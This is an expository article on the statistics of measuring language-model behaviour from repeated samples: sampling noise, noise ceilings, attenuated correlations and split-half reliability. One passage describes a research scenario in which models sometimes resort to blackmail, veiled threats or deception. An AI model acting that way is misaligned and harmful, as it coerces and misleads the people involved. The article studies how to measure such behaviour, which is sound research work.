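# Noise floors for single-prompt measurements of language-model behaviour

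## What is measured when one prompt is sampled several times

A language model usually gives different responses to the same prompt. When asked ten times whether to approve the same loan application, it may approve seven times and refuse three. Measuring how often a model lies, refuses or breaks a rule in a given situation therefore means estimating a frequency, often from between five and a hundred responses. The estimate has a sampling error, as an opinion poll does. The noise floor of such a measurement is the difference to expect from chance alone between two measurements of the same behaviour.

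The error matters most when researchers use the measured frequency to judge something else, such as whether a model can forecast its own behaviour, whether a method for explaining decisions identifies the part of a prompt that mattered, or whether a model behaves consistently. In each case they compare a prediction or an earlier measurement with a rate estimated from a few samples. When the two disagree on one prompt, the cause may be the predictor, the model or error in the measurement.

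### From a prompt to a true rate

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and as T approaches zero the software picks the top token every time. One different token early in a response can change everything after it.

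For a given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over whole responses. In the notation of *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), a response y follows the distribution π(· | x), where the prompt x may include a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the chat history and the user's query. The context is everything the model receives before it responds.

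Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that, for this reason, a single response is not enough to explain what a reasoning model does. They studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. They cut a model's written reasoning at each sentence and let the model continue 100 times from each cut, at a temperature of 0.7. A second model then judged whether each response amounted to blackmail.

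That second model is a grader: a person, a program or another model that turns each response into a yes or a no. Write g(y) = 1 when the grader finds the behaviour in response y and g(y) = 0 when it does not. The true rate is then

p = Σ π(y | x) g(y),

the sum running over all possible responses. For most behaviours nobody can carry out this sum, although for a short fixed continuation one can read its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. An evaluator instead draws n resamples, which are independent responses to the identical prompt under identical settings, and counts k successes. The measured rate is k/n.

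The true rate of a behaviour depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that lowering the temperature changes the expected score, whereas averaging over more samples does not. A behaviour that appears in 30% of responses at temperature 1 may never appear at temperature 0, so switching to temperature 0 removes most of the noise but also changes the rate being measured.

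### The size of the error

Let X be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is p. Because X² = X, the expected value of X² is also p, and the variance of a single response is

Var(X) = E[X²] − E[X]² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent responses add, so the count k has variance np(1 − p). Dividing a count by n divides its variance by n², which gives

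Var(k/n) = p(1 − p)/n.

If a prompt is sampled n times independently and each response has probability p of showing the behaviour, the measured rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. This variance is the rate's Bernoulli noise. Its square root is the standard error that *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) uses for a model's performance on two-choice questions.

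If the true rate is p = 0.3 and the prompt is sampled n = 10 times, the measured rate has a variance of 0.21/10 = 0.021 and a standard deviation of about 0.145. Under the binomial distribution, the measured rate equals 0.3 only 27% of the time, 0.1 about 12% of the time, and 0.5 about 10% of the time. It misses the true rate by 0.2 or more 30% of the time. An evaluator could therefore measure 0.1 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday even if the model had not changed.

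The noise is greatest at p = 0.5, where ten samples give a standard deviation of 0.158, and it shrinks towards either end, falling to 0.069 at p = 0.05. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code evaluation, reports the same pattern for repeated runs on one problem, and adds that the variance within a problem approaches zero as the temperature does.

The formula assumes that the resamples are independent and that p stays constant while the evaluator draws them. Language models meet these assumptions unusually well. Wang contrasts them with human subjects, who cannot answer afresh because they remember their earlier answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) examined a log of repeated attempts at the same problems and found that the success rate on a problem hardly varied between random seeds, with an estimated correlation among the draws of about 0.0007. This result supports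 treating the true rate as fixed, though it comes from one log under one decoding configuration.

Small samples bring a further restriction. With n responses the measured rate can take only n + 1 values, a limit known as quantisation. For n = 5 there are six:

| Successes in 5 | Measured rate | Chance if p = 0.1 | Chance if p = 0.3 | Chance if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 59.0% | 16.8% | 3.1% |
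| 1 | 0.2 | 32.8% | 36.0% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 7.3% | 30.9% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8% | 13.2% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 0.8 | under 0.1% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 1.0 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If the true rate is 0.3, the measured rate cannot match it exactly, because the nearest values on this grid are 0.2 and 0.4. A measured rate of 0.2 would not be unusual under any of the three true rates in the table.

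Evaluators sometimes estimate a rate from only five samples. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can predict their own behaviour. In one example, the model had to estimate how often its solution to a programming task would call a built-in function from a given list. It answered 0.92. One of five sampled solutions called such a function, so the measured rate was 0.20. The scoring rule, one minus the squared error, gave the model about 0.48.

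The model's prediction of 0.92 was wrong, since a true rate of 0.92 would produce one success or none in only about one in 5,000 sets of five samples. The prediction's score is much less certain. The exact 95% confidence interval for one success in five runs from 0.005 to 0.72, and if the true rate were 0.5, the same prediction would have scored 0.82. This evidence would not have shown a prediction of 0.5 to be wrong, because a true rate of 0.5 yields one success or none in five 19% of the time.

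### What a correlation within one context runs over

Researchers often summarise how well predictions match behaviour with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together. A correlation needs several pairs of values, but one fixed prompt has only one true rate for a given behaviour. A correlation within a single context therefore has to be calculated across units, which are the things a researcher varies or compares while the rest of the context stays the same. A unit may be an edit to the prompt, a possible behaviour, a model, or the strength of an intervention on a model's internal activations.

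A common way to measure what influences a model's answer is to delete parts of the prompt. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) divides a prompt into removable segments and runs the model again with each segment missing. It first runs the full prompt ten times and keeps the prompt only if one answer appears in at least 70% of the valid runs. If c is the share of full-prompt runs that give this answer and c₋ₛ is the share when segment s is missing, the effect of the segment is (c − c₋ₛ)/c, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Each segment then has one measured effect, based on as few as five valid runs, and methods for predicting which segments matter are tested against these effects.

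*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) uses the same design in safety research. It deletes messages from the stored context in which a model made a decision, and compares how often the target response appears with and without them. The deletions include the messages an explanation picks out, the strongest single message, and a random choice. A predicted reduction counts as confirmed only if the rate falls by at least half and the two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so a large drop from few samples does not pass.

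Behaviours can serve as units too. Macar and colleagues had their judge sort every response to the blackmail scenario into one of six categories: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception or social engineering, a professional appeal, and acceptance. One scenario thus has six rates, and a forecaster could try to predict which are high and which low. (The six must sum to one, so an error in one rate forces errors in the others.)

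Sampling error can change the ranking of units within a context. Suppose the true rate of some behaviour is 0.1 after deleting one segment and 0.3 after deleting another, and the evaluator draws five samples for each. The measured rates will be in the wrong order 10% of the time and tied 24% of the time. Even a forecaster who knew both true rates would see the predicted order confirmed only about two-thirds of the time. Across many units, these wrong orderings and ties pull the correlation between predictions and measurements towards zero, an effect called attenuation.

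A correlation pooled over many contexts also reflects differences between the contexts, so it can be much higher than the correlation within each one. Suppose three units have true rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in one context and 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 in another. A forecaster who predicts 0.1 for every unit in the first context and 0.9 for every unit in the second reaches a pooled correlation above 0.99 with the true rates, without distinguishing between units in the same context. Sampling noise also lowers the pooled correlation less, because an error of 0.145 is small compared with the gap between the contexts but large compared with the gaps between units within each context.

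Real data show the same split between pooled and within-prompt correlations. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined a language model that scored four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and choosing by its scores captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. Landesberg attributes the gap largely to baseline differences between prompts. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026), which concerns students' work rather than language models, reports a larger gap, with a correlation of 0.415 when the tasks were pooled and 0.015 within tasks. A pooled correlation is the right measure for identifying risky situations, but identifying which sentence of a prompt caused the trouble requires the correlation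 within that context, which is the one noise affects most.

### Noise floor and noise ceiling

The noise floor is how much repeated measurements of the same behaviour typically differ, in the same units as the rates. If the behaviour occurs with probability p = 0.3 and each measurement uses n = 10 samples, two measurements differ by 0.16 on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.145 × √2, or about 0.205. A difference smaller than this is weak evidence that the behaviour changed.

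The noise ceiling is the correlation with the measured rates expected from a perfect predictor, one that outputs every true rate exactly. It equals the square root of the measured rates' reliability, which is the share of their variance that comes from differences in true rates. The ceiling therefore depends on how much the true rates vary between units as well as on the noise. For example, if the units in a context have true rates averaging 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each unit is sampled ten times, the variance of the true rates is 0.010 and the average Bernoulli noise variance is 0.020, so the reliability is one third and the ceiling is 0.58. If the standard deviation of the true rates were 0.2, the floor would barely change, but the ceiling would rise to 0.84.

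Authors use both terms loosely, especially "floor". *DecoyCount* (2026), a visual counting benchmark, defines the noise floor as the standard deviation across three repeats of a whole evaluation. This is 0.70 percentage points, which makes 1.93 points the smallest resolvable gap between two single runs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) starts from the mean absolute difference between two samples from the same prompt. *Instability Floors* (2026), on clinical decisions, counts how often a model's answers to the same prompt differ. For one hosted model, they differed in 10% of comparisons at temperature 1 and 2.4% at temperature 0.

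These definitions give quite different numbers for the same behaviour. At p = 0.3 and n = 10, the standard deviation of one measured rate is 0.145, the mean absolute difference between two measured rates is 0.16, and the probability that two single responses disagree, 2p(1 − p), is 0.42. A reader can't interpret a "noise floor of 0.1" without knowing which definition it uses.

Other papers use "noise floor" for quantities less closely related to the variation between samples of one prompt. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) measures how much irrelevant text changes a model's accuracy on individual questions, and averages the absolute changes. Absolute changes cannot cancel out, so their average is positive even if the text has no effect. The paper calls that positive amount the noise floor, estimates it and subtracts it. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen,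 Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies the term both to reruns of identical prompts at temperature 0 and to harmless rewordings of the prompt. On matched questions, rewording changed results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning did. This shows sensitivity to wording, but a reworded prompt is a different context with its own true rate, so resampling the original prompt cannot reveal the difference.

"Ceiling" also has more than one meaning. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, the "correlation ceiling" limits how many independent samples a set of correlated ones is worth. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) uses the word in the sense given above, for the limit on how well anyone could predict which problems a model will improve on through further training. It puts this limit at about 0.9 for gains averaged over independent training runs. Most of the noise comes from differences between the runs; the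 binomial error of a 64-sample estimate accounts for only 5% to 7% of the variance in the gains of a single run.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, show why a correlation should be reported with its ceiling, the highest value that noise in the measurements allows. They had twelve models and model settings predict their own rates of behaviour in nine evaluations, then correlated predicted with measured rates across the conditions of each evaluation, such as the subjects of an exam. Each condition has its own prompts, so these correlations are across contexts. Even models given the exact test questions reached an average correlation of only 0.24. That figure alone could reflect poor self-prediction or measured rates too noisy for any predictor to match. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a ceiling for every combination of model and evaluation and dropped the combinations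 whose rates were too noisy or too uniform to rank. In the rest, the median prediction reached 27% of its ceiling, a shortfall too large to be explained by noise in the measured rates.

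## How sampling noise lowers a correlation within one context

The noise ceiling equals the square root of the reliability of the measured rates. Both this and the size of the attenuation follow from splitting their variance into two parts.

### Splitting the variance of measured rates

Suppose an evaluator samples each unit in a context n times. Write p for a unit's true rate, m for its measured rate and e = m − p for the sampling error. The expected error is zero for every unit, whatever its true rate, so p and e are uncorrelated across units. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add, which gives

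Var(m) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)/n.

The first term is the spread of the true rates and the second is the average Bernoulli noise. The result holds even though the errors vary in size from unit to unit, because it only requires each unit's expected error to be zero.

The second term depends on the mean μ and the variance of the true rates. Since the average of p² is μ² + Var(p),

average of p(1 − p) = μ(1 − μ) − Var(p).

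The reliability R is the first term divided by the total:

R = Var(p) / [Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)/n].

If every unit has the same true rate, R is zero and all the differences between measured rates are sampling error. Otherwise, R approaches 1 as n grows, because the noise term shrinks.

### Why a perfect predictor reaches only the square root of the reliability

A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. A perfect predictor outputs p itself. Its covariance with the measured rates is Cov(p, p + e) = Var(p), because e is uncorrelated with p. Therefore

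corr(p, m) = Var(p) / [SD(p) × SD(m)] = SD(p) / SD(m) = √R.

Now suppose the evaluator measures the same units again with fresh resamples and obtains m′ = p + e′. The two errors are independent, so the covariance is still Var(p), but both standard deviations now include noise:

corr(m, m′) = Var(p) / Var(m) = R.

A perfect predictor therefore correlates better with a measurement than a second measurement does. At a reliability of 0.25, a second measurement correlates with the first at 0.25, while a perfect predictor correlates with it at 0.5. An evaluator who treats the correlation between two runs as the maximum for any predictor underestimates the maximum correlation. *A new approach to reliability assessment based on Exploratory factor analysis* (2025) derives both results for normally distributed errors of constant variance, though neither assumption is necessary.

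The two measurements correlate only because they share the true rates. *When More Sampling Hurts* describes the same effect in repeated attempts at benchmark problems. Attempts at any one problem were practically independent, so when attempts were pooled over the benchmark, nearly all the correlation between them came from differences in problem difficulty.

For an imperfect predictor f whose errors are unrelated to the sampling errors, the observed correlation is corr(f, p) × √R. Predictions can be noisy too, for example when a model gives a different forecast each time someone asks it. The reliability of the predictions then lowers the correlation as well:

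observed correlation = true correlation × √(R of predictions × R of measured rates).

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) used this formula to judge image models that predict how authentic a picture looks to people. The researchers trained ten copies of each model from different random starting points and took the average correlation between the copies' predictions as the reliability of the predictions. They used this and the reliability of the human ratings to calculate the highest correlation they could expect to observe.

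The result goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. A biographical article by the PMC Lab credits him with introducing the concept of reliability in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904), published while he was a graduate student. The statistician Udny Yule later found a much simpler proof, and his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the attenuation in a few lines, much as above.

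Spearman (1910) reported that critics had come to accept the formula when errors are truly accidental, but doubted that it suited psychology. A person measured a second time may have changed through practice or fatigue, so the difference between the two measurements is not all error. This objection does not apply to independent resamples of a fixed prompt.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to language models in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*. They tested whether the same tasks lose the most accuracy in different models when several tasks share one prompt. They generally estimated each accuracy from five trials, so noise would have lowered the correlation between models. Even after they corrected for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, it averaged only 0.24. Within a single model, across different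 numbers of tasks per prompt, the correlation was 0.81.

The formula fails if the two quantities share sampling errors, which can make the correlation too high. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's uncertainty about each question with how much irrelevant text changed its accuracy on that question. The association was strong when they calculated both from the same trials, but only 0.21 when they used separate trials.

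### A worked example

If the true rates in a context have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.10, most units lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the true variance is 0.010. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, so with ten samples per unit the noise variance is 0.24/10 = 0.024, more than twice the true variance. The reliability is 0.010/0.034 = 0.29, and the ceiling on the correlation is √0.29 = 0.54.

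If we pool the units from many contexts, where the behaviour is rare in some and almost certain in others, the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.30 around the same mean. The true variance is then 0.090, the noise variance is (0.25 − 0.09)/10 = 0.016, and the ceiling rises to 0.92.

| Units compared | Samples per unit | True variance | Noise variance | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
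| One context | 10 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| One context | 100 | 0.010 | 0.0024 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Pooled contexts | 10 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Pooled contexts | 100 | 0.090 | 0.0016 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Pooling raises the ceiling mostly because the true rates are more spread out. It also lowers the average noise a little, because rates far from 0.5 are less noisy, but the pooled ceiling would still be 0.89 with the noise held at 0.024.

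A realistic predictor also makes errors. Suppose its predictions differ from the true rates by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10 in every context. With ten samples per unit, it would reach a correlation of 0.87 over the pooled units and 0.38 within the example context. Its errors are the same size in both comparisons, but a reader who saw only the two correlations might conclude that it recognises risky situations and cannot tell which part of a prompt matters.

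Sampling noise explains only part of the gap between the pooled and within-context correlations. If the evaluator could observe the true rates, the predictor's correlation with them would be 0.95 pooled and 0.71 within the context, because a prediction error of 0.10 lowers the correlation more when the true rates differ by only about 0.10. Sampling noise then lowers the pooled correlation from 0.95 to 0.87 and the within-context correlation from 0.71 to 0.38.

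### Restriction of range

Psychometricians call this problem restriction of range. An entrance exam may predict grades well among all applicants but poorly among admitted students, who all have similar scores. Similarly, units within one context usually share a system prompt, a scenario and most of their text, so their true rates tend to be close together.

If the noise variance is the same in both groups, reliability in the narrower group follows from reliability in the wider one:

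R within = 1 − (1 − R pooled) × Var(m) pooled / Var(m) within.

This textbook formula can give wrong results for rates, because their noise depends on p. In the worked example, it gives a within-context reliability of 0.53 instead of the correct 0.29, because a context centred on 0.5 is noisier than the pool average. Evaluators should therefore calculate the noise separately for each context.

A narrow range of values can also lower a correlation, even when there is hardly any sampling noise. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, had language models play 300 fictional employees over six workdays and rate states such as work engagement and trust in the team. After subtracting each employee's average, they correlated each day's events with that day's ratings. The correlation was 0.059 when the model sampled its ratings at a temperature of 0.8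 and 0.060 at temperature 0, so random sampling did not cause the low correlation.

Vaid and Whillans attribute the low correlation partly to the states they chose. In people, about 75% of the variance in these states is between individuals, which leaves little day-to-day variation to predict. When Vaid and Whillans switched to exhaustion, fatigue and flow, which vary more from day to day, the average strength of the correlations rose from 0.023 to between 0.058 and 0.075. The increase is consistent with restriction of range, but the new estimates are based on only eight relationships per state and are still very small. Vaid and Whillans also point to the models' tendency to give moderate ratings regardless of the day's events.

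### What a high pooled correlation can hide

A low correlation within contexts may also be the correct verdict on a predictor that does well when contexts are pooled. If b is the share of a variable's variance that lies between contexts, then

r pooled = r between × √(b of predictions × b of measured rates) + r within × √((1 − b of predictions) × (1 − b of measured rates)).

Here r between is the correlation between the contexts' average predictions and average measured rates, weighted by the number of units in each context. Subtracting each context's averages from its predictions and measured rates, then correlating the results, gives r within.

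In the worked example with ten samples per unit, about 75% of the variance in the pooled measured rates lies between contexts. A predictor that gives every unit its context's average true rate has a pooled correlation of 0.87. The predictor with errors of 0.10 has the same pooled correlation, although it carries information about individual units. A perfect predictor reaches only 0.92, so the pooled correlation barely separates the three.

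*What Do Digital Traces Predict?* provides evidence that a low within-group correlation can be real. Within tasks that the prediction model had not seen in training, features of the web pages that students had consulted correlated at −0.08 with ratings of the general quality of their answers. Features of the written answers correlated with the same ratings at 0.32, so the ceiling set by noise in the ratings must have been around 0.32 or higher. Unreliable ratings alone therefore cannot explain why the correlation for web-page features was so low.

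The same check works for language models. If one predictor reaches a correlation of 0.5 within contexts and another reaches only 0.05 on the same measured rates, noise in those rates cannot account for the lower correlation. The check needs enough units to show that the difference between the two correlations is not due to chance.

*When are likely answers right?* (2026) examined whether answers that a model assigns a higher probability are more often correct. Among answers to the same question, the correlations were again mostly small, and only one mathematics benchmark showed consistently positive values. Bernoulli noise is an unlikely cause here, because each unit is a single answer that is either right or wrong.

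Pooling can also make a predictor look worse. *Poolwise* (2026) studied reward models, which score responses so that developers can select the better ones or train on them. On one dataset, between 34% and 64% of the variance in six models' scores came from differences between prompts, compared with about zero for human ratings of the same prompts. The first term of the formula is then about zero, and the pooled correlation is 0.60 to 0.81 times the within-prompt correlation, so it understates how well these models would rank responses to a single prompt.

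### Rare behaviours, few units and averages over contexts

The ceiling is often low for behaviours that are very rare or almost certain, even though their Bernoulli noise is small. Suppose the true rates in a context have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With ten samples per unit, the noise variance is 0.0047, about a fifth of its value in the worked example. But the true variance is only 0.0009, so the reliability is 0.16 and the ceiling is 0.40. For still rarer behaviours, the correlation may be undefined because every measured rate is zero. If ten units all have true rates of 0.01, this happens 37% of the time with ten samples per unit.

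The ceiling can be high in such a context if one unit has a much higher value than the rest. With nine units at 0.01 and one at 0.60, the reliability is 0.90, but the correlation depends almost entirely on whether the predictor identifies that one unit. It barely reflects how well the predictor ranks the other nine.

Low rates can also make a model look more stable than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by only 1.0 percentage point per question on a very hard exam. The model had answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with, so they warn that the change may be small partly because its accuracy had little room to fall.

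A context with few units gives an imprecise correlation, however many times the evaluator samples each unit. The usual approximation converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3) for N units. For an observed correlation of 0.54, the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.87 with 10 units and from 0.22 to 0.75 with 30. For an observed correlation of zero, it runs from −0.63 to 0.63 with 10 units and from −0.36 to 0.36 with 30. These intervals are rough for measured rates, which take only a few distinct values. They also assume independent units, an assumption that rates for mutually exclusive behaviours violate.

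Differences between contexts are therefore easy to over-interpret. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* compared students' scores on pairs of tasks, with 17 to 27 students per pair. The correlations for general answer quality ranged from 0.07 to 0.57 across six pairs, and the overall correlation was 0.38. Chance alone would produce about as wide a range if the true correlation were 0.38 for every pair.

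Researchers often average correlations from many contexts to get a more precise figure. With 100 contexts like the worked example, each with ten units and ten samples per unit, a perfect predictor would average about 0.52, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.05. This average is slightly below the ceiling of 0.54 because correlations from small samples are biased towards zero. The narrow interval could wrongly convince readers that the predictor is mediocre.

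Subtracting each context's average and computing a single correlation over all the units does not remove the attenuation either, and it gives more weight to contexts whose rates and predictions vary widely than to those where they are nearly constant. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) gives an example with two equally weighted groups, with correlations of 0 and 1. If both variables have the same variance in each group, the combined correlation is 0.5. Doubling the values of both variables in the second group raises it to 0.8, although neither group's correlation has changed.

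Yule warned in his textbook that adding observations does not reduce the attenuation. Here the observations are units and contexts, and adding more of them only narrows the interval around the attenuated correlation. Taking more resamples of each unit does reduce the attenuation. In the worked example, going from 10 to 100 samples per unit raises a perfect predictor's expected correlation from 0.54 to 0.90.

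## Estimating the noise floor from independent splits

In the worked example, the variance of the true rates was known. With real data, an evaluator has to estimate it and can do so from two separate sets of resamples, because the sets have the same true rates but independent sampling errors.

### The procedure

1. Fix one context and the sampling settings, and list the units to compare.
2. Draw 2m independent responses for each unit and grade each one yes or no.
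3. Divide each unit's responses at random into two sets of m, and compute the rate in each set.
4. Correlate the first set of rates with the second across the units. This is the split correlation, r.
5. Convert r into an estimate of the reliability of the full 2m responses, which is 2r/(1 + r).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for many random divisions and average the results.
7. Take the square root of the average to get the noise ceiling, treating a negative average as zero.
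8. Draw a new list of units from the original list, with replacement and of the same length, and repeat steps 3 to 7. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval.

Randomly splitting the existing responses requires no further model calls. Ten responses can be split into two sets of five in 126 ways, and the noise estimate from any one split depends partly on chance.

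Steps 5 to 7 follow the order that Maier, Gruaz and colleagues recommend in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), an analysis of how neuroscientists estimate the best score a model of brain activity could reach. To avoid extra bias, they advise averaging after the correction but before removing negative values and taking the root. Re Depaolini and Hasson instead averaged the split correlations first, using Fisher's transformation, and then corrected the average. With many units, the two orders give nearly the same result because r varies little between divisions.

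Step 8 resamples whole units because drawing individual responses with replacement could put copies of one response in both halves. Li and colleagues resampled their tasks this way 5,000 times and recomputed every correlation and reliability each time, so their intervals include the uncertainty in the noise correction.

### What the two halves must not share

The method attributes all correlation between the halves to the true rates, so any error the halves share makes the measurements look more reliable than they are. In the worked example, two separate sets of five responses have an expected correlation of 0.17. If the two sets have one response in common, the expected correlation rises to 0.34.

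Cached outputs are a more extreme case. Some software stores the response to a prompt and returns it when the same prompt arrives again. If the second set is a copy of the first, the split correlation is 1 even when every unit has the same true rate. A fixed random seed can have the same effect. vLLM, a program for running language models, returns identical text for the same prompt and seed. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* used vLLM and therefore gave each repeat its own seed, derived from an identifier that included the repeat's number. Counting word-for-word duplicates among long responses is an easy way to check for both problems.

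*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) raises the possibility that completions requested in one call resemble each other more than completions from separate calls. The near-zero correlation between repeated attempts in *When More Sampling Hurts* suggests that this is not a general problem. An evaluator who suspects it can keep each batch within one half of the split, since dividing completions at random would spread each batch's shared error over both halves.

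Error in the baseline also matters when each unit has its own baseline. Li and colleagues correlated accuracy losses, each measured relative to a task's accuracy when presented alone. An error in that accuracy would affect both losses, so they measured everything, including the baselines, in two independent passes and took one loss from each.

### From half-sized sets to the full set

A split correlation applies to rates based on m responses, but the evaluator will normally use all 2m. *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations* describes the same problem in psychological testing, where scores from two halves of a test correlate less strongly than scores from two complete tests would.

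The correction follows from how the noise scales. Let V be the variance of the true rates and B the average Bernoulli noise variance of the full set. Each half has half as many responses and therefore twice the noise variance, so

r = V/(V + 2B).

Rearranging gives B/V = (1 − r)/(2r). The reliability of the full set is then

R = V/(V + B) = 1/(1 + B/V) = 2r/(1 + r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For a set k times as large as each half, it becomes kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

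In the running example, halves of five responses have a noise variance of 0.24/5 = 0.048, so the split correlation is 0.010/0.058 = 0.17. The formula raises this to 0.29, and the square root of that is 0.54. The 0.29 and 0.54 match the reliability and ceiling calculated earlier from the known true rates. With k = 20, the formula gives 0.81, the reliability found earlier for 100 responses per unit.

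The algebra also shows why the correction should come before the averaging. When the rates in the two halves have equal variance, 2r/(1 + r) equals the covariance between the halves divided by the variance of the full set's rates. That variance is the same for every split, so averaging the corrected values is equivalent to averaging the covariances, each of which estimates V, and dividing the result by that variance.

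### Which number to compare a predictor with

Each number suits a different comparison:

| What the evaluator correlates | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Rates from 5 responses with rates from 5 others | 0.17 |
| Rates from 10 responses with rates from 10 others | 0.29 |
| A noise-free prediction with rates from 5 responses | 0.42 |
| A noise-free prediction with rates from 10 responses | 0.54 |

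A predictor that gives one fixed number per unit and is scored against all ten responses should be compared with 0.54. A second measurement of the same size, such as a repeat of the experiment, should be compared with 0.29. If the predictor's score is reported as a squared correlation, its maximum is also 0.29, since 0.54² = 0.29.

Maier and colleagues note that researchers often omit the square root. The omission matters little when reliability is high. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) correlates the kinds of property that 21 language models list for abstract words such as "justice" with the kinds that people list. Its ceiling is the correlation expected between two independent groups of people, about 0.97 in one experiment and 0.91 in the other. Taking square roots would raise these to 0.98 and 0.95, but the best models reached only 0.37 and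 0.33, so the change makes no practical difference. In the running example, however, an evaluator who used 0.29 as the ceiling would accept a predictor as perfect when its correlation with the true rates was only 0.54.

The opposite mistake is to correct a full-sample correlation with half-sample reliabilities. In the running example, this would divide a perfect predictor's 0.54 by √0.17, giving an impossible correlation of 1.31. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) warns of this problem in its own analysis of whether structural statistics of a language model's attention heads correlate with the effects of intervening on them. The analysis does not apply the Spearman–Brown formula, so the paper treats its adjusted correlations as rough diagnostics. It also classes any effect with a split correlation below 0.3 as unresolvable, meaning that a low correlation with that effect is not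 evidence of no association. The running example falls in this class with ten responses per unit, but with 100 the split correlation between halves of 50 would be 0.68.

Zhang and colleagues used the Spearman–Brown formula to compare how irrelevant text affected different models. They measured each question's change in accuracy from 20 trials with the text and 20 without. Split correlations of these changes averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, and 0.50 on a much harder exam. The least reliable model on MMLU-Pro had a split correlation of 0.60, which the formula raises to 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models would therefore appear as at least 0.22. The observed correlations between models were close to zero, so sampling noise alone cannot explain why irrelevant text affected different questions in different models.

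### How a prediction can beat the other half of the data

Suppose a noise-free prediction has a correlation of c with the true rates. Its expected correlation with one half of the data is c√r, while the expected correlation between the two halves is r, or √r × √r. The prediction should therefore correlate more strongly with the first half than the second half does whenever c is greater than √r. In the running example, any prediction with a true correlation above 0.42 should predict the first set of five responses better than the second set does, because the second set has its own sampling errors.

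In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey of Baltimore residents, and asked it the questions that were new in the 2026 survey. Before that survey began, they registered predictions of how 22 questions would rank by average answer, by variance and by the differences between groups. Then 1,161 residents answered the survey. The units here are questions, and the people who answer take the place of resamples.

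To find how well any prediction could do, Bafna and colleagues divided the residents into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' results across questions. (They had not preregistered this part.) They used rank correlations, for which the formulas are only approximate. Their main comparison treats the split correlation as the ceiling, although their appendix gives the correction. Applying it changes the picture:

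| Ranking of questions by | Split correlation | Corrected ceiling | GPT-4.1, full sample | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 71% |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 32% |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 91% |
| Black–White difference | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 70% |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 11% |
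| Full-time–unemployed difference | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 68% |

For the employment difference, GPT-4.1 reached only about two-thirds of the possible correlation when measured against the corrected ceiling. This left room for improvement, even though GPT-4.1 predicted half of the residents about as well as the other half did (0.51 against 0.55). The split correlation is low because the survey included only 51 unemployed residents, which made the measured differences noisy.

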